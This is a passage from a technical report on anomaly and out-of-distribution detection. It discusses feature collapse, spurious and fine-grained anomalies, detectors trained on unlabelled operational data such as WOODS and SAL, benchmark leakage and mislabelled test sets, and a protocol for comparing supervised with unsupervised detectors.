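Here y is the class, and the second term penalises large weights. Any nonzero weight in A applied to the second number adds to the penalty without improving the prediction, so that weight is zero in the best model. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 100) then have the same features, although (1, 100) is nothing like the training data.

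Deep networks are more complicated, so the researchers measured how far their features collapse. They used the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which the features vary. If λ̂ᵢ is the share of the variance in direction i, then

effective rank = exp( −Σᵢ λ̂ᵢ log λ̂ᵢ )

Variance spread evenly over ten directions gives an effective rank of 10. They trained a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, on eight single-domain datasets, including satellite images, tissue samples and photographs of food. On six, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. The other two, rocks and household waste, have much more variety within each class, and their features collapsed far less.

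Such a collapse affects distance scores directly. Let ε be the difference between normal data and anomalies in the directions that separate the classes, and τ² the average squared size of the features in all other directions. Yang, Kar and colleagues bound the difference between the nearest-neighbour scores of the two groups as

W( normal scores, anomaly scores ) ≤ ε + 4τ²

where W is the Wasserstein distance. If both terms are small, the scores are nearly the same. One step of their proof gives a term proportional to τ, which is larger than τ² when τ is small, so the bound is more useful as a description of the failure than as a number. Mahalanobis distance might seem to avoid the problem, because it gives more weight to directions in which normal data vary little. In practice, developers add a constant to each variance to keep the calculation stable, and this limits the extra weight.

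The bound assumes that anomalies are also small in the unused directions. The earlier paper makes the stronger claim that training on one domain removes all information about that domain, though it also analyses partial collapse. The later measurements fit partial collapse better. In 38 of 40 runs, anomalies were larger than normal inputs in the unused directions, so some of the signal remained.

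### Familiar backgrounds and fine detail

A classifier can also give an anomaly similar features to normal data because it relies on the wrong part of the image. *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024) discusses the Waterbirds dataset, in which waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. A classifier can do well on this dataset by recognising the background. A picture of water with no waterbird in it may then get the features of a waterbird. Regmi calls such an image a spurious anomaly because it contains the background that the classifier wrongly relies on.

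On this dataset, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.907 on conventional anomalies and 0.738 on spurious ones. At a threshold that flagged 5% of normal images, it missed 48% of the conventional anomalies and 94% of the spurious ones. Softmax confidence had a smaller gap, 0.798 against 0.772, mainly because it was poor on conventional anomalies too.

Fine-grained anomalies differ from normal data only in detail, as a hen does from the birds in the training set. A network that separates landbirds from waterbirds by their background, or even by their feet, may have no feature that separates a hen from a landbird. A sign classifier can have a similar problem with the right-turn arrow that resembles a left-turn arrow. These anomalies look like the normal data, whereas a spurious anomaly can lack the normal object.

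Regmi's remedy creates outliers from the normal images. It changes the pixels that most affect the score of the correct class and leaves the background almost intact. Training then makes the classifier unsure about the altered images, so the background alone no longer produces a confident prediction. The outliers are close to the normal images and are made from all of them, a kind of coverage the shirts lacked.

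### Telling merged features from overlapping data

A developer cannot tell from a low AUROC alone whether the normal and anomalous data overlap, the features fail to distinguish them, or the score uses good features badly. With examples of the missed anomalies, the developer can find out more in two steps.

The developer first trains a classifier on the detector's existing features, using labelled normal inputs and anomalies, and tests it on new examples. If the classifier can tell the two apart, the features contain the necessary information but the detector's score doesn't use it well. Li and colleagues raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average by selecting the most useful feature directions, which suggests that this problem is common. They needed examples of the anomalies to select those directions, so the technique is useful for diagnosing a detector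 but not for detecting unknown anomalies.

If the classifier fails, the developer repeats the test with another representation, such as an earlier layer, a network pretrained on varied images, or the raw input.

| Classifier on existing features | Classifier on another representation | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Separates the groups | not needed | the score |
| Fails | separates the groups | merged features |
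| Fails | fails | overlapping data, or two poor representations |

The last row is uncertain because the inputs may not overlap, however many representations fail to separate them. The developer must also process both groups of images the same way, as in training.

Yang, Kar and colleagues' results serve as a rougher version of this test, with Mahalanobis distance instead of a trained classifier. They compared DINOv2, a network pretrained on varied images without labels, with networks trained on the normal classes. The anomalies were images either from other domains or from classes in the same domain that they had left out of training. The table shows the share of normal images that each detector flagged when set to catch 95% of anomalies, averaged over the eight datasets.

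| Features | Other domains | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on the normal classes | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| DINOv2, trained further on the normal classes | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| DINOv2, unchanged | 1.1% | 81.2% |

The unchanged DINOv2 features almost perfectly separated normal data from anomalies in other domains, so overlapping data did not cause the other detectors' errors. Training the same network to classify the normal data raised its false-positive rate from 1.1% to 22.3%.

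On held-out classes, by contrast, switching to DINOv2 made the results worse. This does not prove that these classes overlap with the normal ones, since they include dishes that a person can usually tell apart. Yang, Kar and colleagues attribute the failure to features that carry no information about classes. This seems too strong, because Li and colleagues' trained classifier came close to an AUROC of 95% on unfamiliar classes using features from a much larger version of DINOv2. Mahalanobis distance may instead have given too much weight to irrelevant directions. Training a classifier on the DINOv2 features of the held-out classes would help settle this.

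The researchers also tried to combine the strengths of both networks by training their ResNet-50 to predict what remained of DINOv2's features after they removed the directions that separate the normal classes. This cut its false-positive rate from 25.6% to 13.9% for other domains, and from 70.1% to 59.1% for held-out classes, without any examples of anomalies. Classification accuracy rose on average but fell by 4.1 points on photographs of yoga poses.

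Regmi also reports results for another change of representation, a version of Mahalanobis distance that combines features from several layers instead of using only the last. It raised the AUROC on the spurious Waterbirds anomalies from 0.738 to 0.847, so the earlier layers had evidently kept some of the difference between these anomalies and normal images. In a similar test on photographs of faces, both versions missed more than 90% of spurious anomalies, and the cause is unclear.

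The same reasoning applies to the boots that Deep SAD missed after training on shirts. Deep SVDD caught 92% of them at the same false-positive rate, so boots and tops barely overlap as images. Deep SAD's network may have merged their features, or its score may give too little weight to a difference that the features still contain. Training a classifier to tell boots from tops using that network's features would show which explanation is right, but Ye and colleagues did not do this.

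## Using unlabelled operational data as the examples

Testing a detector's features in this way requires labelled anomalies, which someone has to find first. A deployed system records anomalies with almost no effort, but they are mixed with far more normal data. One shortcut is to label all the training data "in" and all the operational data "out", then train a binary classifier to separate them.

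With π again as the share of anomalies in operational data, the density of that data is

p(x|op) = (1 − π) p(x|in) + π p(x|out)

Suppose the developer of the sign detector labels 10,000 training images "in" and 10,000 recent images from the road "out". If 2% of the road images are anomalies, 9,800 of the "out" labels are wrong.

### Why the ranking survives

Dividing both sides by p(x|in) gives

p(x|op) / p(x|in) = (1 − π) + π × p(x|out) / p(x|in)

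As long as π is above zero, the left side increases with the density ratio of anomalies to normal data. With unlimited data, the classifier therefore ranks inputs in the same order as it would if every label were correct, and the developer doesn't need to know π. The table shows the probability of "out" that the best classifier gives an input, first with equal numbers of correctly labelled normal inputs and anomalies, then with the shortcut.

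| Density ratio, anomalies to normal data | Correct labels | Shortcut, 2% anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 49.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 54% |
| 100 | 99% | 75% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the differences are much smaller in the second. An input that is ten times as typical of anomalies as of normal data scores less than five points above one that is certainly normal.

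### Why 51% accuracy can be perfect

Suppose the anomalies never overlap with normal data and the classifier recognises all 200 of them. The other 19,800 images are normal, with 10,000 labelled "in" and 9,800 labelled "out", and nothing in the images distinguishes the two groups. The classifier does best by calling them all "in", which is right for 10,000 of them. Its accuracy is then 10,200 out of 20,000, or 51%. In general, the maximum accuracy is (1 + π)/2, and overlap lowers it further.

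The AUROC shrinks in the same way. If a detector separates anomalies from normal data with an AUROC of A, it separates operational data from training data with an AUROC of ½(1 − π) + πA, which is 0.51 for a perfect detector.

When the advantage is this small, a useless rule can look as good as a useful one by chance. A rule that catches every anomaly and wrongly flags 5% of normal images flags 5% of the training data and 6.9% of the operational data. With 1,000 images in each set, a rule that flags 5% of both at random has about a one in 40 chance of showing a gap that large. A neural network can represent an enormous number of rules, so training may well find a useless one that fits the sample better than the useful one does. With 100,000 images in each set, the chance that any single random rule shows such a gap is practically zero.

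A large network can also reach 100% accuracy on its training examples by memorising which images came from the road, in which case almost all of the accuracy above 51% is useless.

### When normal inputs have drifted

The derivation assumes that normal operational data has the same distribution as the training data. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. If half the road images come from night drives, a classifier that labels every night image "out" is 75% accurate. Recognising every daytime anomaly as well adds only half a percentage point. The classifier will therefore learn to recognise night images, and the detector will flag every ordinary German sign photographed at night.

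Even slight drift harms detection, and it can do so even when normal data moves away from the anomalies. Suppose the training data follows N(0,1), while the operational data is 98% normal inputs from N(−0.5,1) and 2% anomalies from N(3,1). With unlimited data and a threshold that flags 5% of the training data, treating all the operational data as anomalies produces a detector that flags x below −1.66 or above 3.00. It catches 50% of the anomalies, compared with 91% without drift, and wrongly flags 12% of normal operational inputs.

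A better "in" sample can correct this, but more data cannot. If someone checks a few thousand recent road images and keeps the normal ones, both groups will contain the same mix of day and night. Normal images are easy to find because they make up 98 in every 100.

If the developer has good reason to think that about 2% of inputs are anomalies, a classifier whose accuracy on new images is clearly above the 51% limit must be picking up drift.

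### A guarantee that weakens as anomalies get rarer

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, turned the argument about ranking into a general method. Their detector flags as much operational data as possible while flagging at most a share α of normal data. They prove that the best rule for this task also catches the most anomalies at that false-positive rate, whatever the anomalies are.

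However, a small shortfall on the operational data can mean many missed anomalies. Suppose anomalies make up a share π of that data. If a rule has the permitted false-positive rate but accepts a share e more of the data than the best rule does, it misses an extra share e/π of the anomalies. When π is 2%, accepting one percentage point more of the data means missing 50 percentage points more of the anomalies.

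Blanchard and colleagues show that, for sets of rules of limited complexity, the error from finite samples is proportional to 1/π, where π is the fraction of anomalies in the operational data. The error also shrinks roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so if anomalies become ten times rarer, keeping the same guarantee takes about 100 times as much of both normal and operational data.

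When π is zero, the two samples have the same distribution and the classifier can do no better than chance. The proposed remedy is to add uniformly distributed points to the operational sample. The classifier then acts as a density detector if the sample contains no anomalies, and if there are many, they outweigh the added points. Lau and colleagues later supplemented labelled anomalies with the same kind of synthetic point.

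Blanchard and colleagues tested this on 18 small benchmark datasets, using kernel density estimates, which average a small bump placed on each data point. They ranked five methods from 1 (best) to 5 on each dataset. The table gives the average ranks and, for two of the datasets, the AUROC of the method that uses operational data. The density detector, which used only normal data, had an AUROC of 0.793 on "heart" and 0.415 on "splice" throughout.

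| Share of anomalies | Rank, density detector | Rank, with operational data | AUROC on "heart" | AUROC on "splice" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.89 | 4.39 | 0.506 | 0.523 |
| 10% | 2.83 | 4.00 | 0.593 | 0.630 |
| 20% | 3.28 | 3.83 | 0.690 | 0.702 |
| 50% | 4.28 | 1.94 | 0.854 | 0.935 |

The theoretically optimal method clearly did best only when half the operational data were anomalies. At 10% and 20% anomalies, it ranked below the density detector, though neither difference was significant in the paper's test. Versions with added uniform points ranked best at those levels. Some operational samples contained fewer than ten anomalies. On the "splice" dataset, where the density detector did worse than chance, even 10% anomalies helped a lot. Gains were generally largest on data with many features, where the assumption that anomalies are uniformly distributed is probably least accurate.

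### Estimating how many anomalies there are

The same comparison gives information about π. For any detector,

π ≥ 1 − (share of operational data accepted) / (share of normal data accepted)

If the sign detector accepts 95% of normal images and 93.1% of road images, at least 2% of road images are anomalies. The developer can then estimate how many flags are wrong without labelling any of the flagged images. If exactly 2% of road images are anomalies, the detector wrongly flags 5% of the other 98%, which is 4.9% of all road images. It flags 6.9% in total, so about 71% of its flags are false. *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (2022) also learns its score by ordinary classification, and aims to control this share directly.

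The inequality gives only a minimum for the share of anomalies because some anomalies may be indistinguishable from normal data. Suppose 2% of the data are anomalies, all from a camera with a loose cable, which leaves a tenth of its frames undamaged. Those frames look exactly like normal ones, so even unlimited data would reveal a share of only 1.8%.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that π is identifiable if the distribution of anomalies is not itself a mixture that includes the distribution of normal data. This means that p(x|out) / p(x|in) must come arbitrarily close to zero somewhere. Ordinary overlap does not prevent this. For example, if normal data follow N(0,1) and anomalies follow N(3,1), the ratio approaches zero as x goes to −∞.

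Even then, unless the developer assumes more about the distributions, finite data can support a lower limit on π but no useful upper limit, so the developer cannot show that anomalies are rare. However large the sample, anomalies can be too similar to normal data for it to reveal them.

The lower limit also counts drift as anomalies. In the Gaussian example with drift, the detector accepts 95% of the training data and about 87% of the operational data. The lower limit is therefore 8.5%, although only 2% of the operational data are anomalies.

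### WOODS: flagging as much as the limits allow

*Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to neural networks that also have to classify normal images. Its version, WOODS, starts from a trained classifier and uses the classifier's energy as the anomaly score. It is then trained to flag as much operational data as possible while flagging at most 5% of normal training images and keeping the classification loss to at most twice its earlier value.

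Training works as follows:

1. At each step, the network receives a batch of normal images and a batch of operational ones.
2. Its loss counts the operational images it accepts, using a smooth curve instead of a yes-or-no decision, and adds a penalty for breaking either limit.
3. After each pass through the data, the algorithm adjusts the penalties, and makes them steeper if the network is still well over a limit.

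The limits matter because most operational images are normal. Outlier exposure, applied to the same mixture, trains the classifier to be unsure about every image, including the normal ones.

The experiments used half of the CIFAR-100 training images as labelled normal data and mixed the other half with anomalies, which made up 10% of the mixture. In the main test, the anomalies in the mixture came from the same dataset as those used for evaluation. At a threshold that flags 5% of normal images, WOODS missed 11.5% of anomalies on average over five datasets, compared with 18.9% for outlier exposure. Mahalanobis distance, the best of the compared detectors that used only normal data, missed 59.6%. WOODS also assigned 74.8% of normal images to the correct class, compared with 71.7% for outlier exposure.

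This test was favourable in several ways. Both halves of CIFAR-100 have the same distribution, so there was no drift. The researchers also chose settings using images they knew to be anomalies, which a developer with only unlabelled data would not have. And each mixture contained a single kind of anomaly, such as house numbers, so the network had one consistent pattern to find.

When the anomalies in the mixture were varied web images, WOODS missed 55.5% of other images from the same collection. It missed 62.5% when anomalies made up 5% of the mixture and 45.6% when they made up all of it. Outlier exposure missed 75.3% and 44.3% respectively, so WOODS has an advantage only when the outliers are mixed with normal data. Anomalies made up at least 5% of the mixture in all of these tests, but they may make up far less of the data from a road.

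Katz-Samuels and colleagues extend the earlier guarantee to their smooth loss, again with an error proportional to 1/π. They assume that the network can represent only a limited variety of rules, but acknowledge that deep networks can fit even random labels. They suggest that penalising large weights, training for classification at the same time and taking small training steps all limit this flexibility.

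### SAL: picking out likely anomalies first

Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, reduce the number of wrong "out" labels before training the detector. Their method, SAL (Separate And Learn), uses each image's gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect its loss on that image.

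1. SAL trains a classifier on labelled normal images and computes the average gradient over them.
2. It computes the gradient for each operational image, using the class that the classifier predicts as the label, and subtracts the average.
3. It finds the single direction in which these differences are largest overall. Normal images should differ little from the average, so this direction should point towards the anomalies.
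4. It scores each operational image by its squared difference in that direction, and keeps those above a threshold as candidate anomalies. The threshold can be one that, for example, 95% of normal training images fall below.
5. It trains a binary classifier to separate normal training images from the candidates, while continuing to train the network to classify normal images.

With CIFAR-100 as normal data and textures as 10% of the mixture, the filter kept 70% of the anomalies and 3.7% of the normal images. Out of 1,000 operational images with the same mix, it would keep 70 anomalies and about 33 normal images, so about 68% of the "out" labels would be correct, compared with 10% without the filter. If only one image in 1,000 were an anomaly, and the filter did as well as it did with 5% anomalies, only about 2% of the labels would be correct. Even 2% is an optimistic estimate, because with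 so few anomalies the largest differences may no longer point towards them.

The second stage recovers many of the anomalies that the filter loses. The final detector missed only 5.7% of textures, presumably because the ones the filter lost resemble the ones it kept. The filter's score alone missed an average of 33.6% of anomalies over the five datasets, while the full method missed 1.9%. A variant of WOODS with a separate output for detection missed 7.8%.

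SAL also did better than WOODS when the anomalies were close to normal data. With the first 50 classes of CIFAR-100 as normal data and the other 50 as anomalies, SAL missed 29.7% of the anomalies and WOODS missed 41.3%.

Du and colleagues prove bounds on the filter's two types of error and on the final detector's error. The bounds are tight if normal images are easy to classify, the gradients of operational data differ enough from those of normal data, and there is plenty of data. The final bound contains the lowest achievable classification loss multiplied by (1 − π)/π, which is 9 with 10% anomalies and 49 with 2%. This bound also requires more data as the number of weights grows, and deep networks often have more weights than training images. The theory explains why the method can work, but it does not guarantee the near-perfect scores.

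### Anomalies missing from the operational sample

Last month's road images may contain French signs but no Chinese ones. Both teams tested this situation by using varied web images as the anomalies in the mixture and drawing the test anomalies from other datasets. The table shows the share of anomalies missed with CIFAR-10 as normal data, at a threshold that flags 5% of normal images. "Present" means the mixture contained the same kind of anomaly as the test. The column for normal data only shows results for a nearest-neighbour detector with contrastive features.

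| Test anomalies | Normal data only | WOODS, present | WOODS, absent | SAL, present | SAL, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 3.0% | 0.2% | 5.7% | 0.02% | 4.9% |
| Textures | 9.7% | 6.0% | 17.9% | 0.9% | 11.6% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 24.7% | 12.5% | 19.1% | 2.6% | 14.8% |
| Average of five datasets | 10.3% | 3.8% | 9.6% | 0.7% | 7.5% |

Most of the advantage disappears when the mixture lacks the test anomalies. On house numbers and textures, both methods then do worse than the detector trained without anomalies. They still do better on scenes, perhaps because a large collection of web images contains many scenes. The comparison slightly favours the nearest-neighbour detector, which had twice as many labelled normal images.

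On CIFAR-100 the difference is larger. WOODS missed 0.5% of house numbers when the mixture contained them and 71.7% when it contained web images instead. Over all five datasets, WOODS missed 54% of anomalies that were absent from the mixture, while the nearest-neighbour detector missed 46%.

Even a change in how the same image collection is processed can affect detection. Du and colleagues put cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures in the unlabelled mixture and tested SAL on resized ones. SAL missed 43.1% of them, though two earlier methods missed more.

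The choice of score affects how well a detector handles anomalies absent from the operational data. Katz-Samuels and colleagues expected their variant with a separate output to do worse on these anomalies than the energy version, and report that it did in some experiments. The energy score already separates some anomalies from normal data before training on operational images, whereas a new output has to be trained to do so from scratch.

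These results support retraining when new anomalies keep appearing, because each new batch of operational data may contain them. But a classifier can learn an anomaly only after it has appeared several times, so retraining can't help detect the first Chinese sign that a car encounters.

### When no sample is known to be normal

WOODS and SAL rely on clean normal images. Factory or computer network records may not include a clean set of normal data, because some faults or intrusions went unnoticed. *RoCA* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for time series, such as sensor readings.

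RoCA trains a network to place each stretch of data and the network's reconstruction of it close to a common centre. During training it repeatedly scores the data, treats the stretches that fit worst as hidden anomalies, and pushes them away from the centre. Earlier methods often gave suspicious examples no weight, so the detector learned nothing from them. Mou and colleagues report that allowing for hidden anomalies improved performance by 6% on one group of datasets and by 5% to 10% on two larger ones.

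Without a clean sample, however, RoCA cannot use the density-ratio argument. It has to rely on the assumption that the stretches that fit worst are anomalies. A rare but normal event, such as a yearly maintenance shutdown, may also fit badly, and pushing it away would train the detector to flag the next one.

### Wrong class labels are a different problem

A label can also give the wrong class for an image, such as a 30 speed limit sign labelled as an 80. *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024) examines detectors built on classifiers trained on such labels. Every training image is still normal, so any harm to the detector comes through the classifier.

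Wrong class labels can distort a detector's ranking of inputs, whereas wrong "out" labels on normal operational data leave the ranking intact but make it harder to learn. Suppose a tenth of the 30 signs are labelled 80 and all other labels are correct. With unlimited data, the classifier gives a clear 30 sign a 90% probability of being a 30, and gives other clear signs 100% for their own class. Softmax confidence then ranks 30 signs as the most anomalous of the clear signs, and more data with the same errors will not change this. Wrong class labels spread evenly over all classes would leave the softmax ranking unchanged.

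A detector's robustness to wrong class labels is therefore poor evidence of how it would handle operational data labelled "out". The two problems are connected in SAL, because it uses the classifier's gradients to choose its candidates. Wrong class labels raise the lowest achievable classification loss, and SAL's error bound multiplies that loss by 49 when 2% of operational inputs are anomalies.

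## Comparing supervised and unsupervised detectors fairly

On CIFAR-100, WOODS caught nearly all house numbers when its training mixture contained them, but missed most of them when the mixture did not. Testing only the first case would make training on anomalies look far better than testing only the second. A comparison between a supervised and an unsupervised detector therefore depends on which anomalies each was exposed to before the test.

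### A test with three datasets

The traditional test uses one normal dataset and one dataset of anomalies, and often lets a method train or tune on part of the second. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, added a third dataset:

1. Train the method on normal data. For softmax confidence, this means training an ordinary classifier, which leaves only the threshold to choose.
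2. Choose the remaining settings using held-out normal data and one outlier dataset, such as handwritten digits.
3. Measure accuracy on new normal data and a different outlier dataset, such as photographs of clothing.
4. Repeat with every compatible combination of datasets and average the results.

Each of six image datasets served in turn as the normal data, and the outliers came from seven image datasets and two kinds of noise. This gave 308 triplets, compared with 46 pairs in the traditional test. Normal inputs and anomalies counted equally, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

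One method was a binary classifier trained on the normal data and the first outlier dataset. It was nearly perfect when tested on those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the anomalies came from the third dataset. When normal inputs and anomalies are weighted equally, accuracy is the average of the share of normal inputs accepted and the share of anomalies flagged. If the classifier still accepted nearly all normal images, it caught only about 36% of the unfamiliar anomalies.

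The drop shows that the two-dataset score was misleading, but the classifier was not unusually bad on the third dataset. Shafaei and colleagues reported average accuracies between 60% and 78% for all their methods. Most of the other methods had learned much less from the outliers, often only a threshold.

The study does not compare supervised detectors with purely unsupervised ones, because every method used the first outlier dataset to set at least its threshold, which makes them all supervised as this report uses the term. An appendix describes a version of the test for unsupervised methods, which would skip step 2, but Shafaei and colleagues did not run it.

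A threshold chosen this way can also make a good score look bad. For example, the threshold of 5 that separates N(0,1) from N(10,1) catches only 2% of anomalies from N(3,1), although the score ranks them above N(0,1) samples almost perfectly.

### What later comparisons found

*Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani, 2019) repeated the three-dataset test with AUROC, which needs no threshold. Two of the detectors, softmax confidence and the paper's own score, had no settings to tune on outliers. The paper's score uses the angle between an image's features and each class's weights. The other two, ODIN and a version of Mahalanobis distance, have settings that the researchers tuned on one outlier dataset. ODIN rescales the softmax and slightly alters each image to raise the classifier's confidence.

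The AUROC of the tuned detectors varied greatly with the tuning dataset, especially for Mahalanobis distance, while the angle-based score was consistently better. Tuning on handwritten digits or letters worked best for detecting clothing, but other datasets worked best for detecting small photographs of objects. So tuning even a few settings can make a detector specific to the anomalies it was tuned on.

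*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger comparison, covering about 40 methods. It uses different categories of outlier for training, validation and testing, and separates test anomalies close to the normal data ("near") from more distant ones ("far"). The table gives the AUROC for softmax confidence, the best method trained without outliers, and outlier exposure. It leaves out methods that only change how training images are augmented.

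| Normal data | Anomalies | Softmax confidence | Best without training outliers | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.880 | 0.927 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.907 | 0.967 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.778 | 0.884 | 0.814 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | near | 0.833 | 0.837 | 0.848 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | far | 0.901 | 0.945 | 0.890 |

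Outlier exposure did best on all the near anomalies but on none of the far ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training outliers help mainly when they resemble the test anomalies. For CIFAR-100, the training outliers were ImageNet classes very similar to one of the near test sets, although they shared no classes with it.

The fourth column is a demanding standard because its six entries come from five methods, and nobody could have known in advance which to pick. Outlier exposure beat softmax confidence, which anyone could have chosen beforehand, five times out of six. Some methods that were not trained on outliers could also tune their settings on validation outliers, so even this comparison is not strictly between supervised and unsupervised detectors.

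*Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) went further in keeping training and test anomalies apart. It used 158 datasets of measurements over time, such as heart recordings, and treated each in turn as normal. Near anomalies came from the same type of measurement and far anomalies from other types. Detectors tested on near anomalies were trained on far ones, and vice versa. The table shows the percentage of anomalies missed when the detector flags 5% of normal inputs. All rows use the same type of distance score.

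| Training | Single-channel, near | Single-channel, far | Multichannel, near | Multichannel, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 12.9 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Binary classifier | 13.3 | 3.1 | 13.3 | 7.4 |
| Contrastive loss on outliers | 12.6 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| The same, with mixed examples | 12.5 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 3.0 |

The binary classifier did worse than the detector trained without outliers in every column. The contrastive loss, which also trains the network to tell outliers from one another, improved results in three columns and worsened them in the fourth. Mixing examples to make the outliers more varied removed that drop. The results are averages over many datasets, and most of the gains are small.

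This design makes training and test anomalies much less likely to resemble each other, but it also changes the amount of training data. Lunardi and colleagues note that the near outliers are fewer and less varied than the far ones. A poor result on far anomalies could therefore come from training on too few outliers or on the wrong kind.

### How test anomalies leak into training

Leakage occurs when information about the test anomalies reaches a detector before the test. Duplicate images are the simplest case, and researchers can remove them. Keeping training outliers and test anomalies in separate categories is stricter, but the CIFAR-100 result shows that the two sets may still closely resemble each other. For ImageNet's full 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues left out methods that train on outliers, partly because they had difficulty finding training outliers that did not overlap with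 the test anomalies.

Anomalies can also share an artifact of image processing. Techapanurak and colleagues found that widely used cropped images from two datasets had a black frame two pixels wide. With CIFAR-100 as normal data, removing the frame from one of the datasets lowered ODIN's AUROC from 0.945 to 0.885 on one network. Any detector could benefit from such a frame, but one trained on framed outliers has the best chance of learning it.

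Tuning on the test anomalies is a more direct form of leakage, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as pervasive. It is harder to notice when researchers use test results to choose a design. The angle-based detector has no settings to tune on outliers, but Techapanurak and colleagues compared versions of its design using, as anomalies, small ImageNet photographs that were also in the main tests. With CIFAR-100 as normal data, leaving the last layer out of a penalty on large weights raised the AUROC from 0.913 to 0.958. If these results guided the design, the test anomalies influenced a detector that nominally never used them.

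Pretraining can also expose a detector to the test anomalies, as may have happened with CLIP. If both detectors use the same pretrained network, neither has this advantage alone, but the anomalies may still have been in its training data. Anomalies recorded after that data was collected cannot be in it, though similar examples may be.

### Normal images among the test anomalies

The opposite fault is a test set of anomalies that contains normal images. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of several datasets that researchers use as anomalies for ImageNet classifiers. They counted an image as normal if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, even in the background.

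| Test dataset | Share of normal images |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these images belong to categories that overlap with ImageNet classes, as "hayfield" does with "hay". Others contain a normal object by chance, such as a zebra in an image of a striped texture.

Suppose a perfect detector is set to a 5% false-positive rate, and the normal images in Places get the same scores as other normal images. It flags all the real anomalies, which make up 40.5% of Places, and 5% of the rest. Because every Places image is counted as an anomaly, the detector appears to miss 56.5% of them, and its measured AUROC is about 0.70.

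Normal images in an anomaly test set can change which detector looks better. In a photo of an unfamiliar bat, a strong network may recognise oranges in the background and accept the image, while a weaker network recognises nothing and flags it. The test then counts the stronger network as wrong. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the normal images from four of the datasets, on all four the measured error fell more for Mahalanobis distance than for softmax confidence.

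The replacement test set, NINCO, has 5,879 individually checked images in 64 classes. However, whether a background object makes an image normal depends on the application. If a photograph shows both a Chinese sign and a German one, a driver would still want the detector to flag the Chinese sign.

Normal images mixed in with the outliers do less harm in training than in a test set. With unlimited training data, they don't change how the detector ranks images, which is also true when it is trained on unlabelled operational data. In a test set, they distort the result no matter how much data there is.

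### Rankings that change with the random seed

Even a clean test can produce a misleading winner if each detector is trained only once. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained the same classifier ten times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed that sets its random starting weights. The standard deviation of its classification accuracy was only about 0.3 percentage points, but the AUROC of a nearest-neighbour detector on images of house numbers varied by 50 points between the best and worst runs.

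The standard deviation across runs is 14.9 points, so even the average of ten runs has a standard error of almost five points. That is larger than the gap between the best and second-best detectors in an earlier benchmark that Szyc and colleagues cite, which ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 points. Scores that use the classifier's outputs were less sensitive to the seed than those that use its features.

Szyc and colleagues found that, at a 5% false-positive rate, the nearest-neighbour detector caught 19% of house numbers on average, but results differed by 47 points between runs. Changing how the training images were altered had a similar effect. The detector caught 51% of house numbers with one method and 0.1% with another, though the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 94.8% to 89.3%. By contrast, testing a trained detector on different samples of the same anomalies hardly changed the results.

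The amount of normal data can also reverse a ranking. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared detectors on 16 pairs of datasets without using outliers for tuning. Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 12 pairs when they used all the normal training data, but on only three when they used a tenth of it. They attribute this to the difficulty of estimating from few examples how features vary together. None of their detectors beat another on all 16 pairs.

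Detectors can respond differently to how a network is trained, so comparing them on one trained network is not enough. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) isolates the effect of training by keeping the architecture fixed and comparing 21 detectors under different training methods.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

Suppose the developer of the sign detector has French signs, frames from a cracked camera and several other kinds of anomaly, and wants to know whether to train on them. A fair comparison could work as follows:

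1. Sort the anomalies into kinds, and divide the kinds between training, validation and testing. Keep close relatives together, such as frames from cracked and scratched lenses. Save some new examples of the training kinds for the test as well.
2. Give both detectors the same normal images and pretrained network, process all images in the same way, and allow equal effort for tuning.
3. Train the supervised detector on the training kinds and tune it on the validation kinds. Train and tune the unsupervised one on normal data alone.
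4. Set both thresholds on separate normal images, at the same false-positive rate.
5. Repeat the training with several seeds, and rotate the kinds so that each takes a turn in the test.
6. Report the true-positive rate separately for known and unseen kinds, and give the result for every unseen kind, including the worst.
7. Run both detectors, with their thresholds unchanged, on operational data from a later period.

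Which unsupervised detector to compare against depends on the question. Comparing Deep SAD with Deep SVDD shows what labels add to one method, an effect Ye and colleagues measure as the relative scoring bias. A developer deciding what to install needs to compare the supervised detector with the strongest unsupervised one. The two comparisons may give different answers, because a much better model of normal data can improve detection more than a few labels do.

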